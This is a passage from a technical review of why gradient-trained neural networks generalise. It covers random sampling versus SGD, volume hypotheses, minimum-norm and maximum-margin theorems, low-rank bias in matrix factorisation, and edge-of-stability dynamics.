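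The trend is less regular than this suggests. Most of the narrowing had happened by 300 images, and between 300 and 600 SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure it fell further behind. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

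Full-batch training did better than SGD in all six rows of the table, so mini-batch noise was not responsible for the advantage over random sampling.

The amount of data may not fully explain why the earlier studies conflict. Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions generally did better than SGD's, but even with 600 images Pakman and colleagues found SGD ahead by 6.7 to 11.7 points, depending on the network and dataset. Differences in architecture and type of weights may also matter. Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling usually improved with width. They caution that binary networks differ from the usual ones with continuous weights. Nobody has made such estimates for training sets of ordinary size.

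### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

In simpler models, theorems can settle the question, and the answer depends on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which the task is to recover a hidden matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, each measurement being a weighted sum of the entries. In the experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and the learner received 15 measurements, so infinitely many matrices fitted the measurements. But the hidden matrix had rank one, meaning that all its rows were multiples of a single row, so nine numbers were enough to specify it.

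The learner represents its answer as a product of d weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear function between them:

W = W_d ⋯ W₂ W₁

The depth is d, and the width k is the size of the inner dimensions. A solution generalises if it also predicts measurements that the training data leave undetermined.

Their first theorem shows that as the width grows, with depth and data fixed, the chance that a Guess and Check solution generalises approaches the chance for a single random draw that ignores the training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of the order of 1/√k. The theorem assumes independent weights with a symmetric distribution, scaled to the width, and an activation function that satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh or the identity. Under these conditions, the entries of W become independent Gaussian variables as the width grows, so measuring some combinations of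 them gives no information about the rest.

Gradient descent does not have this problem. When its starting weights are small, it tends towards low-rank matrices, and an earlier theorem by Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and others guarantees that it nearly recovers the hidden matrix. That theorem applies to two layers without a nonlinearity, with measurements that approximately preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Together, the two theorems prove that Guess and Check can do worse than gradient descent. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case.

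Depth has the opposite effect. In the second theorem, the chance that a Guess and Check solution fails to generalise is at most of order 1/d. A product of many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. If each layer stretched the second-strongest direction 0.8 times as much as the strongest, the ratio between them would be about 0.11 after 10 layers and 0.00001 after 50. The product is therefore close to a matrix of rank one. Since the theorem assumes that the hidden matrix also has rank one, the deep prior suits the target well. The theorem also assumes no nonlinearity, Gaussian weights rescaled so that the product keeps a fixed size, and the same kind of size-preserving measurements.

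Experiments on networks narrow and shallow enough for Guess and Check agreed with both theorems, including with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that neither theorem covers. The test was not feasible with ordinary ReLU because too few random draws fitted the data. The width theorem fixes in advance how closely a solution must fit the training data, so it leaves open whether a stricter requirement would let wide networks generalise well.

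The width theorem is compatible with Madhow and Wang's result that random solutions generalise even in networks much wider than necessary, because their error bound grows in proportion to the width and so becomes useless if the width increases while the amount of data stays fixed. Their proof also relies on ReLU neurons that output zero over a whole range of inputs, which the activation functions in the width theorem cannot do. Matrix factorisation is an unusual learning problem, since each column of W is the network's output for a different input and these inputs are all at right angles to each other. Photographs of cats resemble each other much more, and a wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The theorem therefore does not imply that very wide image classifiers with random weights generalise no better than chance.

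### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also write about a volume hypothesis, but they measure the local volume, which is the size of the region around one trained network's weights in which the network behaves almost the same. To estimate it, they move the weights in a straight line until the network's output probabilities have changed by more than a small amount, and repeat this in many random directions. Sampling directions evenly mostly misses the few in which the region extends furthest, which makes the estimate far too small, so they favour directions in which the loss is flatter.

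For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate that randomly drawn starting weights would land in this region with probability one in 10^360,000,000. Guess and Check could never find such a model. But the data requirement in the formula above depends on the logarithm of this number, which is about 1.2 billion bits.

They also trained two versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, adding a term to one version's loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. That version still fitted its ordinary training data, but it generalised worse and had a smaller local volume.

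Pakman and colleagues, by contrast, count all the weights, anywhere in weight space, that fit the training data and reach a given test accuracy. This count can disagree with local volume. If each region of good networks has a volume of 10 and each region of bad ones has a volume of 1, but there are a thousand times as many bad regions, the bad networks still fill 99% of the combined volume. Studies that found sharp minima when training on more data suggest that local volume also varies with the loss function and the amount of data.

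Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training reaches each solution with exactly its posterior probability. They find it more plausible that training ends in a particular low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's prior volume, while gradient descent favours some points within that region. Their experiments are consistent with this but do not measure how often training ends in each region.

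### Whether the hypothesis only restates simplicity bias

Pakman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the volume hypothesis, which they study themselves. They argue that it is either circular or ill-defined as a fundamental explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set. Simplicity bias, in contrast, depends only on the architecture and the prior.

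The large volume of good solutions in weight space can explain generalisation only if the architecture favours the target function. Suppose the correct label of every unseen example in a two-class task is reversed, while the training set and network stay the same. The same weights still fit the training data, and every function has the same volume as before, but a solution that scored 90% on the unseen examples now scores 10%. If good solutions filled most of the space before, they now fill very little of it.

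The hypothesis can still be tested, because once the task is fixed, it predicts that random solutions will generalise well. Pakman and colleagues' base network had the same architecture and prior throughout, and therefore the same simplicity bias, yet its typical random solution scored 28.5% on MNIST with 30 training images and 75.0% with 600. So how much of the space good solutions fill depends on the amount of data as well as on the bias.

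Researchers can also test the effect of simplicity bias more directly by altering it. Pakman and colleagues cite later work by Mingard and others, who moved networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which random weights favour simple functions less strongly, and found that generalisation got worse.

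## Which solution gradient descent selects without noise

Full-batch training also beat random sampling in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, so gradient descent must favour some solutions even without mini-batch noise. For simple models, researchers have proved which solution it reaches.

Take a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with inputs (3, 1) and target 10. Every pair of weights on the line 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 fits it, including (0, 10), (4, −2) and (3, 1). With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

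∇L(w) = (3w₁ + w₂ − 10) · (3, 1)

The first factor is the prediction error, a single number, so every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1). Weights that start at (0, 0) can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (3, 1). With a learning rate of 0.05, they move to (1.5, 0.5), then (2.25, 0.75), and so on towards (3, 1), the only point on that line that fits the example.

The line of solutions crosses this path at a right angle, so (3, 1) is also the solution closest to the origin. Its Euclidean norm, √(3² + 1²), is about 3.16, compared with 4.47 for (4, −2) and 10 for (0, 10). The loss has no penalty on large weights. The result depends on the update rule. A rule that used only the signs of the slopes would change both weights equally and end at (2.5, 2.5).

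The solution also depends on the starting point. From (0, 5), gradient descent ends at (1.5, 5.5), the solution closest to that start. Gradient descent doesn't change any part of the starting weights that is at right angles to the data. This may be a simple version of what Liu and colleagues saw when they started plain SGD from weights that had memorised random labels.

### Minimum norm in linear regression

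The argument extends to any linear regression with more weights than examples. The gradient for one example is its prediction error times its input vector. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs.

Suppose training reaches such a sum, w, that fits every example, and let w + v be any other solution. The two make the same predictions on the training inputs, so v is at right angles to every one of these inputs, and hence to w. By Pythagoras,

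‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

Every other solution is therefore longer than w.

A batch gradient is also a weighted sum of the training inputs in that batch. If SGD starts from zero, its weights therefore remain a weighted sum of training inputs, as they do in full-batch gradient descent. If it converges to an exact fit, it finds the same one, though sampling noise changes the path it takes. According to Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, momentum does not change the solution either. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) point out in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that other methods can reach a different solution. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, would fit the example above by raising w₁ alone to 10/3.

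### When a small norm helps

If the targets come from true weights without noise, the minimum-norm solution recovers the part of those weights that lies in the space spanned by the training inputs, and sets the rest to zero. This solution predicts new data well if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions and the true weights lie along them. If the inputs instead spread evenly over 1,000 directions and there are only 100 examples, it predicts poorly. On average, it then captures a tenth of the squared length of the true weights, and its squared error on new data is 90% of that of a model that always predicts zero.

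The solution also depends on the choice of units. Suppose we record the second input in units a tenth of the size, so the example becomes (3, 10). Gradient descent now ends at about (0.28, 0.92), and the second input contributes 9.2 of the predicted 10, up from 1 before. The two models will make different predictions on new examples, even though the measurements are the same.

Writing the same model differently can also change the solution. For example, we can set w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and train u₁ and u₂ instead. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, with very small steps and starting values, gradient descent then approaches the fit with the smallest sum of weights, if it converges to an exact fit. In the (3, 1) example this is (10/3, 0). Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size as well as its input, so w₁ grows like e³ˢ and w₂ like eˢ, where s increases during training. If both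 weights start at 0.001, w₂ is only about 0.015 when the model fits the example. This bias helps when few inputs matter and hurts when many inputs each matter a little.

### Maximum margin in classification

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss or its multi-class version, the cross-entropy. For an example x with label y = ±1, the logistic loss of a linear classifier is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). If some w classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable, and doubling that w lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit. But the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, which can still converge.

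Soudry and colleagues proved that it converges to the direction with the maximum margin, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. For separable data, any starting weights and a small enough constant learning rate, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector w for which y w·x is at least 1 on every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the growing first term determines the direction. Zhao compares this with regression, where likewise only one of infinitely many solutions has the minimum norm.

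The proof relies on the exponential tail of the loss. Once the classifier gets every example right, each one contributes to the gradient with a weight of about e^(−y w·x). If y w·x is 5 for one example and 10 for another, the first has about 148 times the weight of the second. If w doubles in length, the values become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction, so w approaches a sum of these examples with positive coefficients, which is the form of a maximum-margin classifier. According to follow-up work that Soudry and colleagues cite, the direction does not converge to the maximum margin for losses whose tails shrink only polynomially.

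Unlike in regression, the starting weights do not affect the limit, because the growing term eventually becomes much larger than they are. SGD has the same limit. Adam did not reach it in Soudry and colleagues' experiment, although it also classified every training example correctly.

The direction converges very slowly, with an error that falls only like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Between a thousand and a million steps, the loss drops a thousandfold but the error in direction only halves. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines how to speed this up by varying the step size, for instance by taking larger steps as the gradient shrinks.

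Soudry and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. "Validation" refers to images they kept out of training.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

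The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. In the linear theory, the classifier becomes more confident about every example as the weights grow, including the examples it still gets wrong, and the loss on these grows like ln t. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the validation error, not the loss, to decide when to stop. The table is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves generalisation, since the last 2,000 epochs lowered the error by only 0.02 points.

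Classical theorems use the margin to bound the test error. If the longest of n training inputs has length R and the margin is γ, the error is at most of the order of R²/(γ²n), however many weights there are. This bound is useful only if the data allow a large margin. Suppose the n inputs are vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. A linear classifier can then fit any labels, even random ones, and the maximum margin is always 1/√n, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. Gradient descent maximises the margin whether or not the labels are meaningful, so its preference for large margins can explain good generalisation only together with some property of the data.

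*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) derives an error bound for the maximum-margin classifier, assuming that the examples of each class form a cluster with noise in which large deviations are rare. By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, the bound also holds for the classifier that gradient descent approaches, even when there are more weights than examples.

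### Low rank in matrix factorisation

Gradient descent had an advantage over Guess and Check in wide matrix factorisations because it tends towards low-rank solutions. This tendency comes from how a matrix's singular values grow during training. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and the matrix's rank is the number of singular values above zero.

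Gunasekar and colleagues generated 50-by-50 symmetric matrices of rank two and tried to recover each one from 300 random measurements. Gradient descent on the matrix entries could fit the measurements without recovering the hidden matrix. They trained a factor U instead and used UUᵀ as the estimate. With small steps and starting weights close to zero, this reconstructed the hidden matrix well, even though U was large enough for UUᵀ to have any rank.

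Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, work through a case that shows how this happens. Suppose the learner sees the whole target, whose singular values are μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and UUᵀ starts as a small number α times the identity matrix. With very small steps, each singular value σᵢ of the answer follows

dσᵢ/dt = 2σᵢ (μᵢ − σᵢ)

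While σᵢ is tiny, it grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to σᵢ itself. It then rises quickly to μᵢ at a time of about ln(1/α)/(2μᵢ). With α = 10⁻⁶ and target values of 4, 2 and 1, the singular values rise at times of about 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9, so the learned matrix is close to rank one for a while, then rank two, then rank three. If the training data include only some of the entries, a low-rank matrix may already fit them, and training then ends before the other singular values have grown.

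Li and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the problem, gradient descent from starting weights that shrink towards zero follows the same path as a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. This procedure first looks for a rank-one fit, then raises the permitted rank by one whenever it gets stuck above the minimum.

Depth strengthens the effect. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that in a product of N matrices whose starting weights are suitably balanced between layers, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to

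N σ^(2 − 2/N)

times the pull of the loss in that direction. With a single matrix, the size of σ makes no difference. Under an equal pull, a singular value 100 times smaller than another grows 100 times more slowly in a product of two matrices, and about 460 times more slowly in a product of three.

Arora and colleagues tested this by hiding some entries of 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When few entries were visible, products of three and four matrices recovered the rest much more accurately than products of two. All three did well when many entries were visible. Products of two matrices were also more sensitive to the size of the starting weights. The same pattern of slow and then rapid growth appeared when they trained on 10,000 film ratings.

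### Why no norm describes this preference

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a matrix factorisation finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result. If the conjecture held in general, the nuclear norm would have the same role here as the Euclidean norm has in linear regression.

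Arora and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on the idea that gradient descent on a matrix factorisation minimises the nuclear norm. When few entries of the matrix were visible, the factorisations reached a larger nuclear norm than necessary, but a lower effective rank, a version of rank that gives small singular values less weight. They also recovered the hidden matrix better than a method that minimises the nuclear norm. Li and colleagues then constructed a counterexample in which the smallest possible nuclear norm is 400, but gradient descent approaches a rank-one solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

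Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, went further with a two-by-two matrix whose top row is (a, 1) and bottom row is (1, 0), where the learner has to fill in a. The nuclear and Euclidean norms are both smallest at a = 0. As a grows, the two singular values approach a and 1/a, so the matrix gets closer to rank one without reaching it.

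The answer depends on the determinant of the learned matrix,

w₁₁w₂₂ − w₁₂w₂₁

Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant's sign cannot change during training with very small steps and balanced starting weights. For common random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time. When it is positive, the product w₁₁w₂₂ must stay above about 1 as w₁₂ and w₂₁ approach 1. Training also drives w₂₂ towards 0, so the missing entry w₁₁ has to grow without limit. By the time w₂₂ has fallen to 0.01, w₁₁ is above about 100. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, while the effective rank falls towards its minimum. The observed value of w₂₂ does not have to be exactly 0 for the missing entry to become large. If it were 0.01, the missing entry would still have to exceed 100.

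Whether favouring low rank helps depends on the hidden matrix. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 free numbers, so a learner that favours low rank can recover it from a fraction of its entries. But if the missing entry in the two-by-two matrix is actually 0, the prediction for it gets worse the longer training continues, even as the fit to the visible entries improves.

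### Margins in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin result to deep nonlinear networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and L is then the number of layers. For weights θ and output f(θ; x), the normalised margin is the smallest value of

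y f(θ; x) / ‖θ‖^L

over the training examples. Dividing by ‖θ‖^L ensures that the margin cannot grow merely because the weights do.

The theorem assumes a loss with an exponential tail and a network that already classifies every training example correctly with a sufficiently low loss. It covers ordinary gradient descent for smooth networks, and the limit of infinitely small steps for ReLU networks. From that moment on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the difference between the two versions shrinks to zero. For the exponential loss, whose sum over the examples is 𝓛, the smoothed version is

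ln(1/𝓛) / ‖θ‖^L

Each small movement of the weights partly lengthens θ and partly turns it. Because the network is homogeneous, lengthening θ raises the numerator by at least as large a percentage as the denominator. Turning θ lowers the loss further without adding length, so it can only increase the ratio. The ratio cannot exceed the largest normalised margin the network can achieve, which limits how much θ can keep turning as it grows. Lyu and Li use this to prove that any direction the weights settle on satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.

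These conditions guarantee the largest margin in a linear classifier but not in a deep network, where a point can meet them without being a maximum, just as it can have a zero gradient without being one. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent misses the largest margin.

Progress is slow here too. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant learning rate, and its normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The margin also grew in networks with bias terms, which the theorem does not cover. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theorem to a family of other update rules, each with its own kind of margin, including one that uses only the signs of the gradient.

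The architecture determines how a preference among weights becomes a preference among functions. Arora and colleagues summarise earlier results for linear networks with one output. Gradient descent approaches the ordinary maximum-margin classifier at any depth if the layers are fully connected, but if they are convolutional, it favours classifiers that use few spatial frequencies, and the result depends on depth. Soudry and colleagues add that a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions with equally short weights, so gradient descent probably has further preferences among them.

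### Problems where no regulariser explains SGD

Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD: The Role of Implicit Regularization, Batch-size and Multiple Epochs*, prove that one explanation these theorems suggest does not hold in general. The explanation is that SGD generalises because it behaves as if it minimised the training loss plus some hidden penalty R(w). They study stochastic convex optimisation, where a learner uses n random examples to try to minimise the true loss, which is convex and is the average loss over all possible examples.

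For any penalty chosen before the data arrive, there is a problem on which minimising the training loss plus the penalty leaves the true loss a constant amount above its lowest value, even if the learner tunes the penalty's strength to the data. On the same problem, one pass of SGD over n examples comes within about 1/√n of the lowest true loss.

In the construction for the squared-norm penalty, the best weights are w* = (1, 0, 0, …). Each example has a random mask that keeps about half the coordinates of w − w* and sets the others to zero. The loss is the length of the remaining vector with probability 0.6, and minus that length with probability 0.4. The positive terms outweigh the negative ones on average, so w* has the lowest true loss.

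With enough coordinates, however, one will happen to be masked in every positive example and unmasked in every negative one. Increasing that coordinate's weight lowers the training loss without limit while raising the true loss. A squared-norm penalty strong enough to prevent this also pulls the first weight well away from 1. One-pass SGD avoids this problem because every step uses a new example, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true loss.

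Full-batch gradient descent does not have this advantage. Kale and colleagues construct another problem on which its error shrinks no faster than about n^(−5/12), whatever the learning rate and number of steps, whereas SGD achieves n^(−1/2). With a million examples, and ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.003 and 0.001. They also discuss an earlier result by Assaf Dauber and others for problems in which the loss on every example is convex. In that setting too, no penalty from a certain broad class reproduces SGD's choice, but a learner with a suitable squared-norm penalty still does as well as SGD.

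The penalty must be fixed in advance for these results to hold. A penalty that could depend on the data in any way could be lowest at whatever weights SGD returned, so it would not explain why SGD returned them. The constructions are worst cases. The one above needs exponentially more weights than examples, though Kale and colleagues mention a variant in which the number of weights is proportional to the number of examples. They also give a two-layer ReLU network, with a restricted first layer, for which SGD can succeed but minimising the training loss fails.

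This does not contradict the minimum-norm theorem, which is about which exact fit gradient descent selects. In a single pass, SGD need not fit its training data, and not fitting it can be the reason SGD succeeds. The single-pass result is therefore more relevant to language models that see each text once than to image classifiers trained for hundreds of epochs.

Exact fits sometimes cannot be described this way either. For a single ReLU neuron with the squared loss, any function of the weights that is always smallest at the exact fit gradient descent reaches from zero with very small steps must be constant everywhere except at zero, so it cannot distinguish one solution from another. The Euclidean norm is still a rough guide, because the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest norm of any exact fit.

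### How far the theory reaches into realistic networks

Rigorous results still come mostly from shallow or linear models, matrix factorisation and noise-free training, according to Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. They try to measure the hidden penalty in larger networks instead of deriving it. If training stops where the gradient of the loss is not zero, they treat the final weights as the minimum of the loss plus an unknown penalty R. The two gradients must then cancel:

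∇R = −∇L

After choosing a form for the penalty, such as λ‖w‖², researchers can estimate λ by regression, with one equation per weight in the network.

The method recovered moderate-strength penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added to deep ReLU networks, as well as the penalty that theory predicts for stopping linear regression early. It was less successful with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In networks trained on MNIST with dropout, a squared-norm penalty accounted for only a small part of the gradient. Networks retrained with the fitted penalty in place of dropout did not match the originals' test performance, so a single norm describes dropout's effect poorly.

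This method would find no penalty in the (3, 1) example, because the final gradient is zero and there is nothing to cancel. The same applies to any network trained to an exact fit with very small full-batch steps. Which solution the network reaches depends on its starting point and the directions the gradients can take, and this dependence can't be detected from the final gradient.

Maria Matveev, Vít Fojtík and colleagues report in LMU Munich's *Paper Deep Dive* (2026) that the tendency towards a small norm conflicts with a tendency towards low sharpness when the learning rate is large enough for training to operate at the edge of instability. In their experiments, neither tendency alone was enough to explain generalisation, and a balance between the two performed best. The minimum-norm and low-rank theorems do not capture this conflict because it depends on steps of finite size.

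## What large steps and mini-batch noise add

Many of the theorems on minimum norm, low rank and margins assume very small steps. In that limit, gradient descent follows a smooth curve called the gradient flow. Practical training takes steps large enough to leave this curve, and SGD's steps are noisy as well. Both the larger steps and the noise can change which solution training reaches.

### The modified loss

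Gradient flow moves the weights continuously with velocity −∇L. Because the gradient changes along the way, after a time η the weights have moved by

−η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L

plus smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. A gradient descent step uses the gradient at its starting point throughout, so it moves them by only −η∇L. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out which flow would end where the step does. Its velocity needs an extra term, −(η/2)H∇L, to cancel the second-order one. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², this is the gradient flow of a modified loss:

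L + (η/4) ‖∇L‖²

Gradient descent therefore behaves as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes, and the penalty grows with the learning rate. Over one step, the modified flow differs from gradient descent by order η³, compared with η² for the original flow. For example, on the loss ½cw² with ηc = 0.1, a gradient descent step multiplies w by 0.9, while the original flow multiplies it by 0.9048 and the modified flow by 0.9003.

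The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not rule out any exact fit. It changes the route, and so it can change which fit training reaches. Take the earlier two-weight network, with weights u and v and half the squared error as the loss. Its solutions lie on the curve uv = 1 and have a sharpness of u² + v². Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, but each gradient descent step multiplies it by

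1 − η²(uv − 1)²

which brings the two weights closer to equal size. From u = 3 and v = 1, gradient flow reaches a solution with a sharpness of about 8.2. Gradient descent ends at 7.9 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 7.5 with 0.15. Barrett and Dherin saw the same trend in experiments with this model. They also added the penalty explicitly to the loss of a residual network on CIFAR-10, and its test accuracy improved.

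The approximation fails when ηc is not small. At ηc = 1.5, a step multiplies w by −0.5, which moves it to the other side of the minimum. The modified flow would multiply it by 0.07, and no gradient flow in one dimension can cross a minimum. Adding more correction terms does not help, because on this loss their sum converges only when ηc is below 1.

### The penalty on disagreement between batches

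*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to SGD that shuffles its data and visits each of m batches once per epoch. Let gₖ and Hₖ be the gradient and Hessian on batch k at the start of the epoch. By the time SGD reaches batch j, each earlier batch k has moved the weights by about −ηgₖ, which changes the step on batch j by η²Hⱼgₖ. Over all possible orders, k comes before j half the time, so on average the epoch's second-order term is half the sum of η²Hⱼgₖ over all j ≠ k.

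Gradient flow over the same total time would include the pairs with j = k too. SGD lacks them because a step cannot respond to its own movement. The missing terms amount to a penalty on the squared length of each batch gradient, and the modified loss is

L + (η/4) ‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖gₖ − ∇L‖²

The last term penalises weights at which the gradient differs between batches. In the one-weight example with slopes 1, 3, 5 and 7, the average squared batch gradient is 16 for the full batch, about 17.7 for batches of two and 21 for batches of one. When batches are small and gradients vary enough, the penalty is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Smith and colleagues could close the gap in test accuracy between small and large learning rates by adding the penalty to the loss.

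Their derivation keeps terms of order (mη)² and drops those of order (mη)³. With 500 updates per epoch and a learning rate of 0.1, mη is 50, so the dropped terms are unlikely to be negligible. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme approximation. The formula also describes the average over all possible batch sequences, and a single run can deviate from that average.

Momentum adds penalties of its own, because each update also contains gradients from earlier weights. If β is the fraction of the previous update that each step retains, the memory adds

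ηβ / [2(1 − β)²] · ‖∇L‖²

according to Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*. At β = 0.9 the coefficient is 45η. Plain gradient descent with steps ten times as long, which moves the weights about as far, has a coefficient of only 2.5η. There is also a penalty on the variance of the batch gradients, with a coefficient of about 2.4η. This may be part of the reason why momentum alone rescued SGD from the random-label starting point, although coefficients this large can easily take the approximation outside its valid range.

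In Adam, memory can instead favour sharper regions. Cattaneo and Shigida find that a longer memory of past squared gradients strengthens this effect with large batches but counteracts it with small ones.

### The edge of stability

On the loss ½cw², which has curvature c, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If c exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so w changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. Training converges at a curvature of 190, where the factor is −0.9, but at 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps w is 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

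This suggests that full-batch training can work only if the sharpness stays below 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others found that it regularly rises above this limit and comes back. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical run of a transformer learning to classify some of the CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness rose to 200, the value of 2/η here, by about step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the training loss went up. But the sharpness soon fell below 200 without any intervention, and the swings died down. This sequence repeated, and the sharpness stayed near 200 while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. The initial rise in sharpness, called progressive sharpening, remains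 unexplained.

The fall in sharpness is easier to understand. Consider a valley with the loss

L = ½ y x²

where y is the curvature in the x direction. The slope with respect to y is ½x², which is never negative, so any movement away from x = 0 makes gradient descent lower y. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. If training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 21, x swings from side to side for about 35 steps with growing size, up to about 1.5. By then y has fallen to 20, and the swings start to shrink. When they have died out, y is about 18.9.

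Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee showed in 2023 that general losses work in a similar way. Let S be the sharpness and u the top eigenvector at a point w. At a distance x from w along u, the gradient is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The second term changes sign with x and produces the swings. The third term, which textbook analyses of gradient descent leave out, keeps the same sign, so every step on either side also moves the weights toward lower sharpness.

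### The averaged path

Individual swings are hard to predict, but Cohen and colleagues found that the path becomes much simpler when they average over them. The average of x is zero, so the second term disappears. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

which Cohen and colleagues call the central flow. The value of σ² follows from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. The swings must be just large enough to offset progressive sharpening, which gives

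σ² = −2 (∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

Substituting this value removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. At the edge of stability, gradient descent therefore still lowers the loss, but only in directions that keep the sharpness at 2/η. When the sharpness is below 2/η, the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

Several eigenvalues often reach 2/η together. The central flow then represents the swings by a covariance matrix, which must be zero in every direction whose curvature is below 2/η (Regis and Chewi, 2026, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*). Regis and Chewi also derive central flows for Adam and other methods with momentum. Their alternative, the rod flow, tracks the midpoint and separation of consecutive weights, so it keeps the cycles of growing and shrinking swings that the central flow averages out.

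Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally, but in their experiments it stayed close to the actual weights over long runs, while gradient flow drifted away. They also found that the modified loss was slightly more accurate than gradient flow while training was stable, but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the gap between gradient flow and the actual weights arises. This result is evidence against Barrett and Dherin's suggestion that their approximation covers much of the range of learning rates used in practice.

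### What settles at 2/η with mini-batches

The central flow describes full-batch training. With mini-batches the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that settles at 2/η whatever the batch size. They call it Batch Sharpness and define it as

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

where g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian on a random batch B, and E is the average over batches. It measures how curved a batch's own loss is in the direction of the step that SGD takes on that batch, with more weight for batches that have large gradients.

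Suppose a model has one weight w and two training examples, with losses ½w² and (3/2)w². The curvatures are 1 and 3, so the full-batch sharpness is 2. With batches of one, the gradients are w and 3w, and Batch Sharpness is (1 × 1 + 9 × 3)/(1 + 9), or 2.8. This is higher than the full-batch sharpness because the example with more curvature also has the larger gradient. Once Batch Sharpness passes 2/η, where η is the learning rate, a step on average raises the loss even on the batch that produced it. Here that happens at a learning rate of about 0.71, while full-batch training remains stable up to 1.

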